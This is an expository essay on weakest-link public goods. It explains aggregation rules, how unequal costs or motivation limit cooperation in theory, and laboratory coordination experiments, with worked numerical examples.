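# The weakest-link problem in public goods with unequal members: how differences in cost or motivation undermine cooperation

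## What is a weakest-link public good, and in what ways can its members differ?

A public good is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. The standard example is national defence, and others include clean air and street lighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the two properties economists use to identify one. The good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can prevent people who did not contribute from using it.

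A weakest-link public good is one whose amount depends on the smallest contribution in the group. The usual example is a sea wall around a low island, which keeps water out only up to the height of its lowest stretch. This need not cause much trouble if the islanders all want the same protection and can all afford it. Problems are more likely when they differ, because the islander with the least reason to build can limit everyone else's protection.

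### Free-riding and the linear public goods game

Non-excludability tempts people to free-ride, or enjoy the good without paying towards it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whether Sally pays (100 against 25) or not (0 against a loss of 50). The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station never goes on air, even though both would gain from splitting the bill.

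That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, write the condition as V_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ V_i(d_i, s_−i). Here V_i is person i's payoff, s_i is what i does, s_−i is what everyone else does, and d_i is any other choice open to i. The condition must hold for every person. An outcome can meet it without being good for anyone, as in Bob and Sally's case.

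The linear public goods game extends the same temptation to larger groups. Each of G people decides whether to pay a fixed contribution cost, c_G, into a common pot. The pot then grows by an enhancement factor, r, and all G members take equal shares of it, including those who paid nothing. In evolutionary models, where individuals copy others who earn more, a member who pays is a cooperator and a member who does not is a defector. Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour (2024), in *Co-evolution of Cooperation and Epidemic Spreading*, use this game as one half of a model of disease. Leaving the disease aside for a moment, and writing N_c for the number of other members who pay, the payoffs are:

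Cooperator: r × c_G × (N_c + 1) / G − c_G

Defector: r × c_G × N_c / G

Subtracting the first from the second eliminates N_c, so defecting yields c_G × (1 − r/G) more than cooperating, however many others cooperate. A contributor gets back r/G of each unit paid in, so free-riding is more profitable whenever r is below G. The group as a whole gains from every contribution when r is above 1, so the dilemma exists when r is between 1 and G.

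In a group of five with r = 1.5 and a contribution cost of 1, each unit contributed becomes 1.5 units, of which each member receives 0.3.

| Other members who pay | Payoff from paying | Payoff from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The gap is 0.7 in every row. All five would earn 0.5 if everyone contributed, but in the only Nash equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone earns nothing. If r were 6, each unit would return 1.2 to the member who contributed it, so even a selfish member would contribute.

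### Hirshleifer's island and the aggregation rules

The linear game assumes that contributions add up, so a unit from one member is as good as a unit from another. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many public goods follow a different aggregation rule, the rule that turns individual contributions into the amount of the good. He described two alternatives to the sum: the minimum, which he called the weakest-link rule, and the maximum, or best-shot rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with city defences. The sum rule applies if the city's safety depends on the strength of a single wall, and that strength depends on the builders' combined effort. The minimum applies if the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point. The maximum applies if there are several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

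Hirshleifer's own example was an island he named Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast, and no authority can make anyone build higher. When the sea rises above the lowest dyke, the whole island floods. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original article, gives the amount of protection as X = min x_i, where x_i is what inhabitant i builds.

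Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a two-person textbook example of a weakest-link public good. Contributing costs 1, and each person receives 2 only if both contribute. Two contributors therefore earn 1 each, while a lone contributor loses 1 and the other person gets nothing. If the other person contributes, you earn 1 by contributing and 0 by holding back, so you gain nothing by free-riding. Both contributing is a Nash equilibrium. Neither contributing is also an equilibrium, since nobody wants to contribute alone, and there is a third in which each person contributes with probability one half. Two identical people can fail to cooperate because each fears that the other will hold back.

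Under a strict minimum rule, nobody can free-ride, because a member who builds no dyke leaves everyone unprotected, including themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways a lack of incentives can undermine a public good: either nobody produces it, or some members produce it inefficiently while the rest enjoy it without contributing. A member who contributes nothing under the minimum rule can cause only the first. People often call the same person a "weakest link" and a "free-rider", but that is accurate only if the good follows a rule other than the strict minimum.

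Brooks argues that the island of Anarchia is a poor example of the minimum rule. If two people divide a square island down the middle, each owns a stretch of coast equal to two sides of the square. The more anxious owner can also build a dyke along the border between the properties. That owner then pays for three sides of dyke instead of two, and the neighbour's low dyke no longer matters. The geometry is correct, but it weakens the example more than the rule. Brooks also lists a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship, and a faster ship that goes on ahead gives up the convoy. For any supposed weakest-link good, it is therefore worth asking whether members can buy protection separately, and at what price.

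### The weaker-link rule

Few real goods depend only on the smallest contribution. Arce and Sandler think the extreme rules are uncommon among international problems and prefer an intermediate one, the weaker-link rule, under which the smallest contribution matters most, the next smallest somewhat less, and so on. Their examples include eradicating pests, protecting networked computers against viruses and stopping the smuggling of endangered species. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, also uses this rule to model border defences against foreign plants and animals, so effort beyond the lowest level still helps, but by less and less.

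For such cases, Hirshleifer ranked the contributions from smallest to largest, gave each a weight, and added up the weighted contributions: X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … , with the weights falling as the contributions rise. This formula gives the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The table applies the different rules to three members who contribute 1, 3 and 5, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ chosen for illustration.

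| Aggregation rule | Amount of the good | If the lowest member adds 1 | If the highest member adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Weaker-link | 3.75 | 4.75 | 4 |
| Minimum (weakest-link) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum (best-shot) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Free-riding becomes possible again under the weaker-link rule. In one of Arce and Sandler's numerical games, two players can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. One unit from one player gives both a benefit of 2. A second unit raises the benefit to 4 if the other player supplies it, but only to 3 if the same player does. The game has seven Nash equilibria. In three, the players contribute equal amounts, and these are also equilibria under the minimum rule. In two more, one player contributes a unit and the other free-rides by contributing nothing. In the last two, both contribute, but in unequal amounts.

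*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) uses another formula for goods between the sum and the minimum. Each contribution is raised to a power ρ, the results are added with weights, and the total is raised to the power 1/ρ. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. When ρ is negative, one member who contributes nothing reduces the good to zero, as on the island, whereas under Hirshleifer's weights the same member only lowers it. The term "weaker-link" therefore covers both kinds of good.

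### Infection and herd immunity

The weakest-link idea entered evolutionary modelling through one public good, protection against disease. Noori and colleagues use the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model for the disease half of their model. It suits infections that people can catch repeatedly. Everyone is either susceptible or infected. A susceptible person catches the infection from an infected contact at rate α_0, and an infected person recovers at rate μ without immunity, becoming susceptible again immediately.

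Suppose everyone in a population mixes with everyone else, and let I be the infected share. New infections appear at the rate α_0 × I × (1 − I), and people recover at the rate μ × I. These rates balance when I = 1 − μ/α_0. The 2024 paper uses α_0 = 1 and μ = 0.3 for its well-mixed population, so in the long run 70% of people are infected at any time if nobody takes precautions. If α_0 is below μ, people recover faster than they pass the infection on, and it dies out.

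If a share p of the population takes a precaution that protects them completely, only the others can catch or carry the disease, and the balance becomes I = 1 − p − μ/α_0. With the same numbers, the infection disappears once p reaches 70%, so the remaining 30% are also safe without having done anything. This is herd immunity, in which enough people are protected that the infection cannot persist even among the unprotected. The term is a little loose in an SIS model, because nobody becomes immune by recovering. Herd immunity is a public good because the unprotected cannot be excluded from the benefit and do not use it up, and they are its free-riders. At p = 60%, a tenth of the population is always infected, all of them among the unprotected 40%. The unprotected are then a reservoir, a set of members among whom the infection persists and from whom it can keep returning to the rest.

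Herd immunity in this simple form depends on whether the total share of people protected reaches a threshold, so it follows neither the minimum rule nor a plain sum. One careless person in a thousand changes almost nothing. *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading* (Noori, Azimi-Tafreshi and Salahshour, 2026) describes a "weakest link" problem in its epidemic model and cites Hirshleifer for the term. The model's payoffs are those of the linear game, minus an infection cost, c_I, for anyone who is infected. Contributions are therefore added together, and the people with little to lose do not literally set the level of protection for everyone. The term is an analogy, and a fair one as long as nobody applies results that depend on the minimum rule to this model.

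### How members can differ

Much of the basic theory treats the members of a group as identical. Arce and Sandler deliberately leave out differences between members. Without that assumption, members can be unequal in several ways, which do not all have the same effects.

Members can differ in contribution cost, as when one islander has clay nearby and another has to cart it across the island. They can also differ in how much they lose if the good fails, which in the epidemic models is the infection cost. Varian combines the two differences in one expression. Member i receives a value v_i if the system works and bears a cost c_i for each unit of effort, so the expected payoff is v_i times the probability that the system works, minus c_i times the effort. Halving the value has the same effect on i's choice as doubling the cost, because only their ratio matters. Unequal costs therefore need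 not mean unequal motivation, since a member with twice the cost and twice as much at stake will want the same level of effort as everyone else.

Perceived risk is the harm a member expects to suffer if the good fails, whether or not the expectation is accurate. Of Brooks's two islanders, the one keener on a high dyke is "the more nervous character or perhaps the less able sailor". A poor sailor stands to lose more in a flood, while a nervous islander may only believe this. Either would build a dyke of the same height, but new information could change the nervous islander's mind and would not make the other a better sailor. In what follows, "unequal motivation" covers differences in contribution cost, infection cost and perceived risk.

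Members can also differ in wealth. In the model that Cornes and Hartley build on, each member divides a fixed income between private spending and the public good, and members want more of both as they grow richer. A poor member may therefore contribute little despite caring a great deal about the good. Varian regards income as a natural concern for military alliances, whose members range from rich countries to poor ones, but a minor one for teams of programmers keeping a computer system running.

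Finally, members can differ in how many connections they have. In the network models of Noori and colleagues, a member with k neighbours plays k + 1 public goods games, one centred on each neighbour and one on itself, and can catch the disease from any neighbour. A hub, a member with far more connections than average, therefore incurs the contribution cost more often, runs a greater risk of infection and can infect more people. Unequal network position is a separate kind of difference from unequal cost or motivation, because two members can fear the disease equally and face the same cost for each precaution but have very different numbers of connections.

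The 2026 paper reports that unequal infection costs lower cooperation while hubs raise it, so inequality alone cannot explain the loss of cooperation. Which of these differences reduce cooperation, and under which aggregation rule?

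## Why does the least motivated member set the level for everyone?

Members can make up for each other's missing effort under the sum rule, but not under the minimum rule. Varian's model includes both rules, so we can change the rule while keeping the members the same.

### One model, two rules

The members' efforts, x_i, combine into F, which is either their sum or their minimum, and the system works with probability P(F). More effort always raises this probability, but by less and less. With v_i as the value of a working system to member i, and c_i as the cost of a unit of effort, the expected payoff is:

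P(F) × v_i − c_i × x_i

Suppose i is the only member. One more unit of effort raises the probability of success by P′(F), the slope of P, which is worth v_i × P′(F) to i. It pays to add effort until this gain has fallen to the cost of a unit, at the point where:

P′(F) = c_i / v_i

The effort that satisfies this equation is i's preferred level. It rises with v_i/c_i, which Varian calls the benefit-cost ratio.

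Under the sum rule, each member wants the total to reach their own preferred level and does not care who supplies it. Each therefore contributes only enough to cover any shortfall left by the others. Suppose Ann's preferred level is higher than Ben's. Ann adds to the total until it reaches her level, which is already more than Ben wants, so he contributes nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, the member with the highest benefit-cost ratio makes all the contributions.

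Under the minimum rule, each member matches the lowest effort among the others, up to their own preferred level. A common effort level is therefore stable only if no member prefers a lower one, so the highest stable level is the one that the member with the lowest benefit-cost ratio prefers. If the group tried to go higher, that member would cut back and the rest would follow.

### Three members with unequal costs

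Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each value success at 1, and let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). The slope is e^(−x), so a member with cost c stops adding effort when e^(−x) = c, which gives a probability of success of 1 − c. Ann's cost is 0.1, Ben's is 0.2 and Carl's is 0.6, so they prefer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which take 2.30, 1.61 and 0.51 units of effort.

If efforts add up, Ann supplies 2.30 units alone and the system works with probability 0.9. If only the smallest effort counts, Ann and Ben lower theirs to Carl's 0.51 units and the probability is 0.4. If all three had faced their average cost of 0.3, the probability would have been 0.7 under either rule, so unequal costs raise it when efforts add up and lower it when only the smallest counts.

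| Costs | Rule | Probability of success in the best equilibrium | Probability that would be best for the group | Combined payoff in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Sum | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.74 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | Sum | 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.47 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Minimum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | Minimum | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.74 |

Under the minimum rule, the group does best if all members raise their contributions together until P′(x) equals their mean cost, because one more unit from each of the n members costs the sum of their costs and brings each of them a gain of P′(x). Left to themselves, they stop where P′(x) equals the highest cost. The shortfall therefore comes entirely from the gap between the highest cost and the mean, and it disappears if the members are identical. Under the sum rule, even identical members contribute too little, because whoever contributes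 ignores the benefit to everyone else.

Carl has a good reason to hold back. If everyone supplied the 1.20 units that would be best for the group, Ann's payoff would rise from 0.35 to 0.58 and Ben's from 0.30 to 0.46. Carl's would fall from 0.09 to −0.02, so he would be better off with no system at all. Ann and Ben would gain 0.39 between them and Carl would lose 0.12, so they could compensate him for the extra effort and still be better off.

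The improvement under the sum rule depends on how the inequality arises. It occurs here because spreading the costs around an average of 0.3 gives Ann a cost of 0.1. If Carl's cost instead rose to 0.6 while the other two stayed at 0.3, the probability would remain at 0.7 under the sum rule but still fall to 0.4 under the minimum rule.

### Olson's claim about the great and the small

Under the sum rule, Ann gets 0.67 after subtracting the cost of her effort, while Ben and Carl each get 0.9 without contributing. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, described this pattern as a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he did not mean "exploitation" as a moral judgement. A "great" member is one who receives a large share of the group's total gain, such as the owner of vast estates when a group campaigns for lower property taxes. Once this member has provided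 as much of the good as he wants, nobody else has a reason to provide more. Olson also concluded that a group of unequal members tends to come closer to the best amount of the good than an otherwise identical group of equals.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the argument to defence. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same costs, but Big Atlantis valued defence more. If each kept the forces it would have bought alone, the alliance would have more than either thought worth paying for at the margin. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total equals what it would have bought alone. That total is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

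Their figures for NATO in 1964 fit the theory loosely. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg, the smallest member, 1.7%. But Portugal, the second smallest, spent 7.7%, more than any member except the United States. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence is about 0.49 across the 14 countries, and 0.73 without Portugal.

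Some of the looseness is expected, because the extreme result in which one member pays for everything ignores income. A country that has already spent heavily on defence is less willing to give up other goods, and an ally that gets free protection has more left to spend, including on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser think these income effects are probably very important in practice. The effects make the division of costs less lopsided, but not proportional.

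When everyone chooses at once, the great member cannot credibly threaten to contribute nothing, because she would want to make up the shortfall herself. *The Logic of Collective Action* similarly argues that in bargaining, a large member who withholds the good suffers more than the small members it is trying to frighten. If Ann could commit herself to contributing nothing, Ben would supply 1.61 units, and she would enjoy a probability of 0.8 without contributing, instead of her 0.67. Varian shows that a highly motivated member who moves first can sometimes do this.

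### Between the sum and the minimum

Olson's result requires one member's effort to be a good substitute for another's. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie asked how good a substitute it has to be in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects* (2007). In their model, members are identical except that each receives a different fixed share of the output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one member's effort can replace another's. It is infinite under the sum rule and zero under the minimum rule.

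In their equilibrium, the ratio of two members' efforts equals the ratio of their shares raised to the power of this elasticity. If one member's share is four times another's, that member works 16 times as hard at an elasticity of 2, four times as hard at 1, and twice as hard at ½. As the elasticity approaches zero, the two efforts approach equality, although one member still has four times as much at stake. The gap in effort therefore narrows gradually towards the downward matching that Varian's model produces under the strict minimum rule.

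Ray and colleagues prove that when the elasticity is 2 or lower, any shift towards equal shares raises the group's combined payoff. Above 2, some unequal division does better than equal shares for certain group sizes. At an elasticity of 2, members can partly cover for each other, unlike under the minimum rule, so inequality can do harm even without a strict weakest link. The proof is about dividing a fixed total of shares, so it does not directly show what happens when members differ in cost.

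### Why larger groups become less reliable

Varian finds that adding members to a group of identical members leaves the best equilibrium unchanged under both rules. Size matters when costs vary, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost, who sets the limit under the minimum rule, and someone with a very low cost, who supplies the effort under the sum rule.

Suppose each member's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and keep the same formula for P. With n members, the highest cost averages n/(n + 1) and the lowest averages 1/(n + 1). The average probability of success is therefore 1/(n + 1) under the minimum rule and n/(n + 1) under the sum rule. These probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75 in a group of three, and 0.1 and 0.9 in a group of nine. The average cost does not change as the group grows, so under the minimum rule the best level for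 the group stays at about one half while the level it reaches keeps falling.

### Capping a group and free-riding on it

Carl holds the other two back, but he is not a free-rider. Under the minimum rule everyone supplies the same 0.51 units, so the others supply no extra effort for him to benefit from. He also bears the highest cost, 0.31 compared with Ann's 0.05, and has the lowest payoff of the three.

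Under a weaker-link rule, Carl becomes a free rider. Suppose that the smallest effort has a weight of 1, the next ½ and the largest ¼. With the same costs, the system now works with probability 0.6. Another unit from Carl would raise that probability at a rate of 0.4, which is less than his cost of 0.6, so he contributes nothing and Ann and Ben keep the system going. His payoff rises from 0.09 under the minimum rule to 0.6, because he no longer limits the others and benefits from their effort without contributing.

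The two problems also look different to the other members. Free-riding makes contributions visibly unequal, whereas a capped group may look fair and harmonious because everyone contributes equally, even though most members would willingly do more.

### A ceiling, with many equilibria below it

The least motivated member sets the highest level the group can sustain, but the minimum rule doesn't guarantee that the group will reach it. If Ann and Ben each supply 0.2 units, Carl can do no better than match them, and then none of the three gains by changing alone. Any common effort from 0 to 0.51 units is an equilibrium, and the probability of success ranges from 0 to 0.4. All three members prefer the higher equilibria to the lower ones, so many economists have assumed that the group will choose the highest. Cornes and Hartley point out that experiments give this assumption only qualified support.

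One argument for expecting the highest equilibrium is that it is the only one when members act in turn and can see what the others have done, as Varian shows. Whoever moves first knows that the next member will match any effort up to their own preferred level.

Cornes and Hartley's own method for choosing among the equilibria gives a less encouraging result. They replace the minimum with a slightly softer rule, which has only one equilibrium with a positive amount of the good, and follow that equilibrium as the rule approaches the minimum. It usually approaches a level below the highest one. For Ann, Ben and Carl, it approaches the point where P′(x) equals the sum of their costs, 0.9, and the probability of success is only 0.1.

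This happens because, when efforts are nearly equal, each member's extra unit raises the good by only a fraction of a unit, and these fractions add up to one. Each member therefore gets only part of the benefit of working harder. With three costs of 0.3 the answer would also be 0.1, so in that equilibrium the spread of costs makes no difference and Carl is no more to blame than anyone else. The method does not describe how real people choose, but it shows that the least motivated member determines the outcome only if the group coordinates on its best equilibrium.

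### When members do not know each other's costs

The model also assumes that Ann and Ben know Carl's cost. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, drop this assumption. Each member knows only their own cost and how likely the various costs are in general. An extra unit from a member with cost c is useful only if everyone else contributes at least as much. If contributions fall as costs rise, this happens when all the others have costs below c, an event whose probability is H(c). With v(G) as the value of an amount G of the good, and g as the member's contribution, the member stops where:

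v′(g) × H(c) = c

If costs were known, the weakest link would stop contributing where v′(g) = c. Since H(c) is below 1 for everyone except a member with the highest possible cost, everyone else stops before v′(g) falls to their own cost. Even the actual weakest link does this, because somebody else might be weaker still. The good therefore falls short of the level that the highest actual cost would allow.

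The shortfall grows quickly with group size. In one of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, v(G) = G − ½G², and each member's cost lies between 0 and 1, with probability c^t of being below c. With t = ¼, low costs are common and the average cost is 0.2. Their formula for the average amount of the good is 1 − n × (average cost), and the table compares it with the ceiling under known costs.

| Members | Average amount with known costs | Average amount with private costs |
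|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0 |

These figures are for the best equilibrium in each case. In a group of five, private information alone prevents the good from being provided, even though most members have low costs.

The pattern is different if every cost in some range above zero is equally likely. Members then all contribute the same amount whatever their costs, and in the best equilibrium that amount suits a member with the highest possible cost. The level therefore depends on how unmotivated a member could be, even if nobody in the group is that unmotivated.

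A change in one member's cost prospects also affects the other member. If two members both have t = ¼ and an actual cost of 0.2, each contributes 0.70. If one of them becomes more likely to have a high cost, with t = ½, that member's contribution at the same actual cost falls to 0.68. The partner's contribution falls further, to 0.61, because the partner's own prospects are unchanged but the partner now expects to meet a weaker link. The published version, *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019), confirms that the reverse also holds, so better cost prospects for a single member benefit everyone. It also reports that making members more alike can sometimes lower their payoffs, so the rule that similarity helps does not always hold when information is private.

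If members can tell each other their exact costs before contributing, honest reporting is an equilibrium and the group reaches the ceiling again. A member's report affects the outcome only if it is the highest cost reported, and then an honest report produces the level that member prefers. Coarser messages fail. If members can say only whether their prospects are good or bad, everyone wants to say "good" to encourage the others to contribute more.

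In *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, Li (2023) tested the effect of private costs on 80 undergraduates who played a minimum-effort game in small groups. Hiding the other players' costs seemed to change effort in the early rounds, but the difference faded over later rounds. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns a single decision, because players who meet repeatedly can observe how much effort to expect. The result suggests that private costs matter most among strangers, or when a group has only one chance to provide the good.

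### When members can protect themselves separately

Brooks objects that the lowest contribution seldom determines what real members get, because they can often protect themselves. Besides the islander's border dyke, he gives historical cases. The *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic in wartime without a convoy because she could outrun submarines. Convoys left behind ships that had engine trouble. In the First World War, enemy troops could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing.

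The strength of the objection depends on how much separate protection costs. In the three-member example, Ann would rather protect herself alone than accept Carl's level if a unit of separate effort costs her less than about 2.9 times as much as a unit of shared effort. Ben's limit is about 1.7 times. On Brooks's square island, the ratio is only 1.5 because separate protection involves three sides instead of two, so both would leave the shared effort. If separate protection cost ten times as much, neither would leave, and the minimum rule would describe their situation well.

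When the two islanders protect themselves separately, they build five sides of dyke in total, although four around the coast would have been enough. The less anxious neighbour also benefits from the border dyke, and now needs only two sides for complete protection instead of three. The minimum rule had prevented free-riding, but it returns once the keener member can act alone.

The member with the least interest in the shared good may also be the one who leaves. In *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) study computer users who can protect the network or insure themselves, for example by keeping backups. Protection follows the minimum rule, while insurance helps only the person who buys it. Suppose a user expects to lose 10 from attacks if nobody takes precautions, and can buy full protection for 4 or full insurance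 for 6. If everyone else protects fully, protection is the better choice. If any other user protects at less than two thirds of the full level, insurance is better, because the remaining losses and the cost of protection would total more than 6.

Now suppose one user can buy insurance for 3. This user will insure and stop protecting regardless of what the others do, which makes the others' protection worthless. Some of them can insure too, but those who find insurance too expensive have to bear the full loss. A private alternative thus means that members who can afford it no longer depend on the weakest link, but it can also create a weakest link where there was none. A larger network is more likely to include someone who finds insurance cheaper than protection, so Grossklags and colleagues expect full protection to become rarer as networks grow.

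## What happens when people with unequal costs play a weakest-link game?

Under the minimum rule, the member with the highest cost limits what a group can achieve, but it is unclear from theory whether real groups reach that limit. Groups often fall short even when every member faces the same cost, so experiments on identical players give a baseline for judging how much harm unequal costs do.

### Identical players

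In the best-known experiment of this kind, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 students to choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each player's payoff in dollars was:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Everyone earns 1.30 if all choose 7, and 0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only 0.10. Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone prefers the one with the highest effort.

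In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) reports that players' first choices of effort varied widely, but 72% of players had dropped to 1, the lowest level, within ten rounds. They do not seem to have misunderstood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7, the highest level, at once and 96% did so by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, players' effort collapsed again. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and 90% of those players reached 7 within seven rounds.

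Large groups do worse because a single low choice wastes everyone else's effort. Suppose you expect each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Compared with the safe choice of 1, choosing 7 earns you 0.60 more if all the others choose 7 and 0.60 less if any of them chooses 1. To justify choosing 7, you therefore need at least an even chance that they all choose 7. That means being 50% confident in a single partner, but about 95% confident in each of 14 others who decide independently.

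Crawford shows that players who simply learn from experience face the same difficulty. In his simplified game with two effort levels, players who meet in random pairs do better by choosing the higher effort as long as fewer than half the population choose the lower one. If the whole population plays together, a single low choice makes the higher effort unprofitable for everyone else.

Other researchers have found the same collapse in groups as small as six. But in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when effort costs little, when the best outcome pays much more than the safe one, when the game lasts longer, and when players can talk. The 1990 experiment had few of these advantages, so its result is a poor guide to how often ordinary groups fail.

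Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, seem at first to have found the opposite when they compared the sum, minimum and maximum rules. Their results supported the prediction that people free-ride least under the minimum rule and most under the maximum rule, strongly when players moved in turn but only partially when they all chose at once.

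The two findings are compatible because low effort under the minimum rule is a precaution rather than free-riding. A player who chooses 1 in van Huyck's game does so in case someone else does. Moving in turn removes much of that worry, as Varian's model predicts.

### Unequal costs with the same average

Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006), in *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, added unequal costs to a game of this type. They recruited 320 students at the University of Valencia and put them in 80 groups of four, which stayed together for 30 rounds. The instructions described each group as a firm whose employees spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week on a costly activity. With E_i as player i's hours, C_i as the cost of each hour, and B as a bonus that everyone receives for each hour of the lowest effort, player i earned:

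200 − C_i × E_i + B × min(E_1, E_2, E_3, E_4)

The average cost was 7 in every group, but the four members' costs followed one of four patterns: 7-7-7-7, 1-9-9-9, 5-5-9-9 or 5-5-5-13. The bonus was 8 for the first ten rounds and 14 for the other twenty. Players knew which costs were present in their group. After each round they saw all four efforts in order of size, but could not tell who had chosen which.

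With a bonus of 8, anyone with a cost of 9 or 13 would lose money on every hour, even if the others matched it. The only equilibrium in the unequal groups was therefore for everyone to choose zero, and by round 10 the lowest effort was zero in all 61 of them. In the equal groups, any common effort was still an equilibrium, but a player had to be about 96% confident in each of the other three before going from 0 to 10 hours was worthwhile. The lowest effort was also zero in 16 of those 19 groups, so most of them failed even though their costs didn't rule out success.

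The comparison is more informative from round 11, when the bonus of 14 exceeded every cost in the experiment. All four patterns then had the same best equilibrium, in which everyone works 40 hours and the average payoff is 480. Because the highest-cost member no longer set a different theoretical cap for equal and unequal groups, these rounds could show whether unequal costs make it harder for a group to recover from failure.

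A player who goes from 0 to 10 hours pays 10 × C_i for certain, and receives an extra 140 only if all three others do the same. If each of them does so independently with probability p, the move raises the player's expected earnings when p³ is greater than C_i/14. Brandts and colleagues calculate this for costs of 1 and 9, and the same formula gives the other rows.

| Cost per hour | Gain if all the others match | Loss if any of them does not | Confidence needed in each |
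|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 10 | 42% |
| 5 | 90 | 50 | 71% |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 79% |
| 9 | 50 | 90 | 86% |
| 13 | 10 | 130 | 98% |

A player with a cost of 1 risks very little by going first. Brandts and colleagues therefore expected low-cost players to act as leaders, and a single low-cost player to be especially effective because everyone would see who the natural leader was. So unequal groups should have recovered better than equal ones, and the 1-9-9-9 groups best of all.

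That did not happen. The table gives the average lowest effort in hours and the average payoff per round after the bonus rose.

| Costs | Groups | Lowest effort, rounds 11–20 | Lowest effort, rounds 21–30 | Payoff, rounds 11–20 | Payoff, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-7-7-7 | 19 | 19.1 | 19.2 | 294 | 301 |
| 1-9-9-9 | 20 | 18.6 | 21.6 | 289 | 335 |
| 5-5-9-9 | 21 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 255 | 318 |
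| 5-5-5-13 | 20 | 12.7 | 17.3 | 264 | 310 |

Every pattern improved after the bonus rose, but none came close to 40 hours. For ten rounds, the 5-5-9-9 and 5-5-5-13 groups lagged about six hours behind the other two patterns. Before round 21, the experimenters paused to announce that the bonus would stay at 14, and this restart helped the lagging groups catch up.

The evidence for the early gap is weak. When Brandts and colleagues compared the groups' lowest efforts with those of the equal groups, the difference was significant at the 10% level for the 5-5-9-9 pattern and narrowly missed that level for the 5-5-5-13 pattern. The evidence was stronger for individual efforts, which were lower in both patterns at the 5% level. Neither measure differed significantly in the last ten rounds.

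The equal groups had the lowest average payoff at the end. Their members worked on average almost five hours more than the member of their group who worked least, and those extra hours earned nothing. In the unequal groups, the average excess was between two and three hours. Payoff differences of this size could be due to chance, but there is no sign that unequal costs did lasting harm.

### Why the low-cost players did not lead

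Groups recovered when several players raised their efforts sharply at the same time. Brandts and colleagues call a player a strong leader if they raised their effort by at least 20 hours when the bonus rose. The lowest effort in round 20 averaged 4 hours in groups with no strong leaders, 8 with one, 10.9 with two, 24.1 with three and 27 with four. So one willing player could do little without others, however low their cost.

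Low-cost players were also no more willing than others to take the lead. About 50% of them became strong leaders, compared with 60% of high-cost players. The number of other group members with the same cost was a better predictor of whether a player would lead. Among players with a cost of 5, 43% led if one other member had the same cost and 55% led if two did. Among players with a cost of 9, the shares were 57% and 68%.

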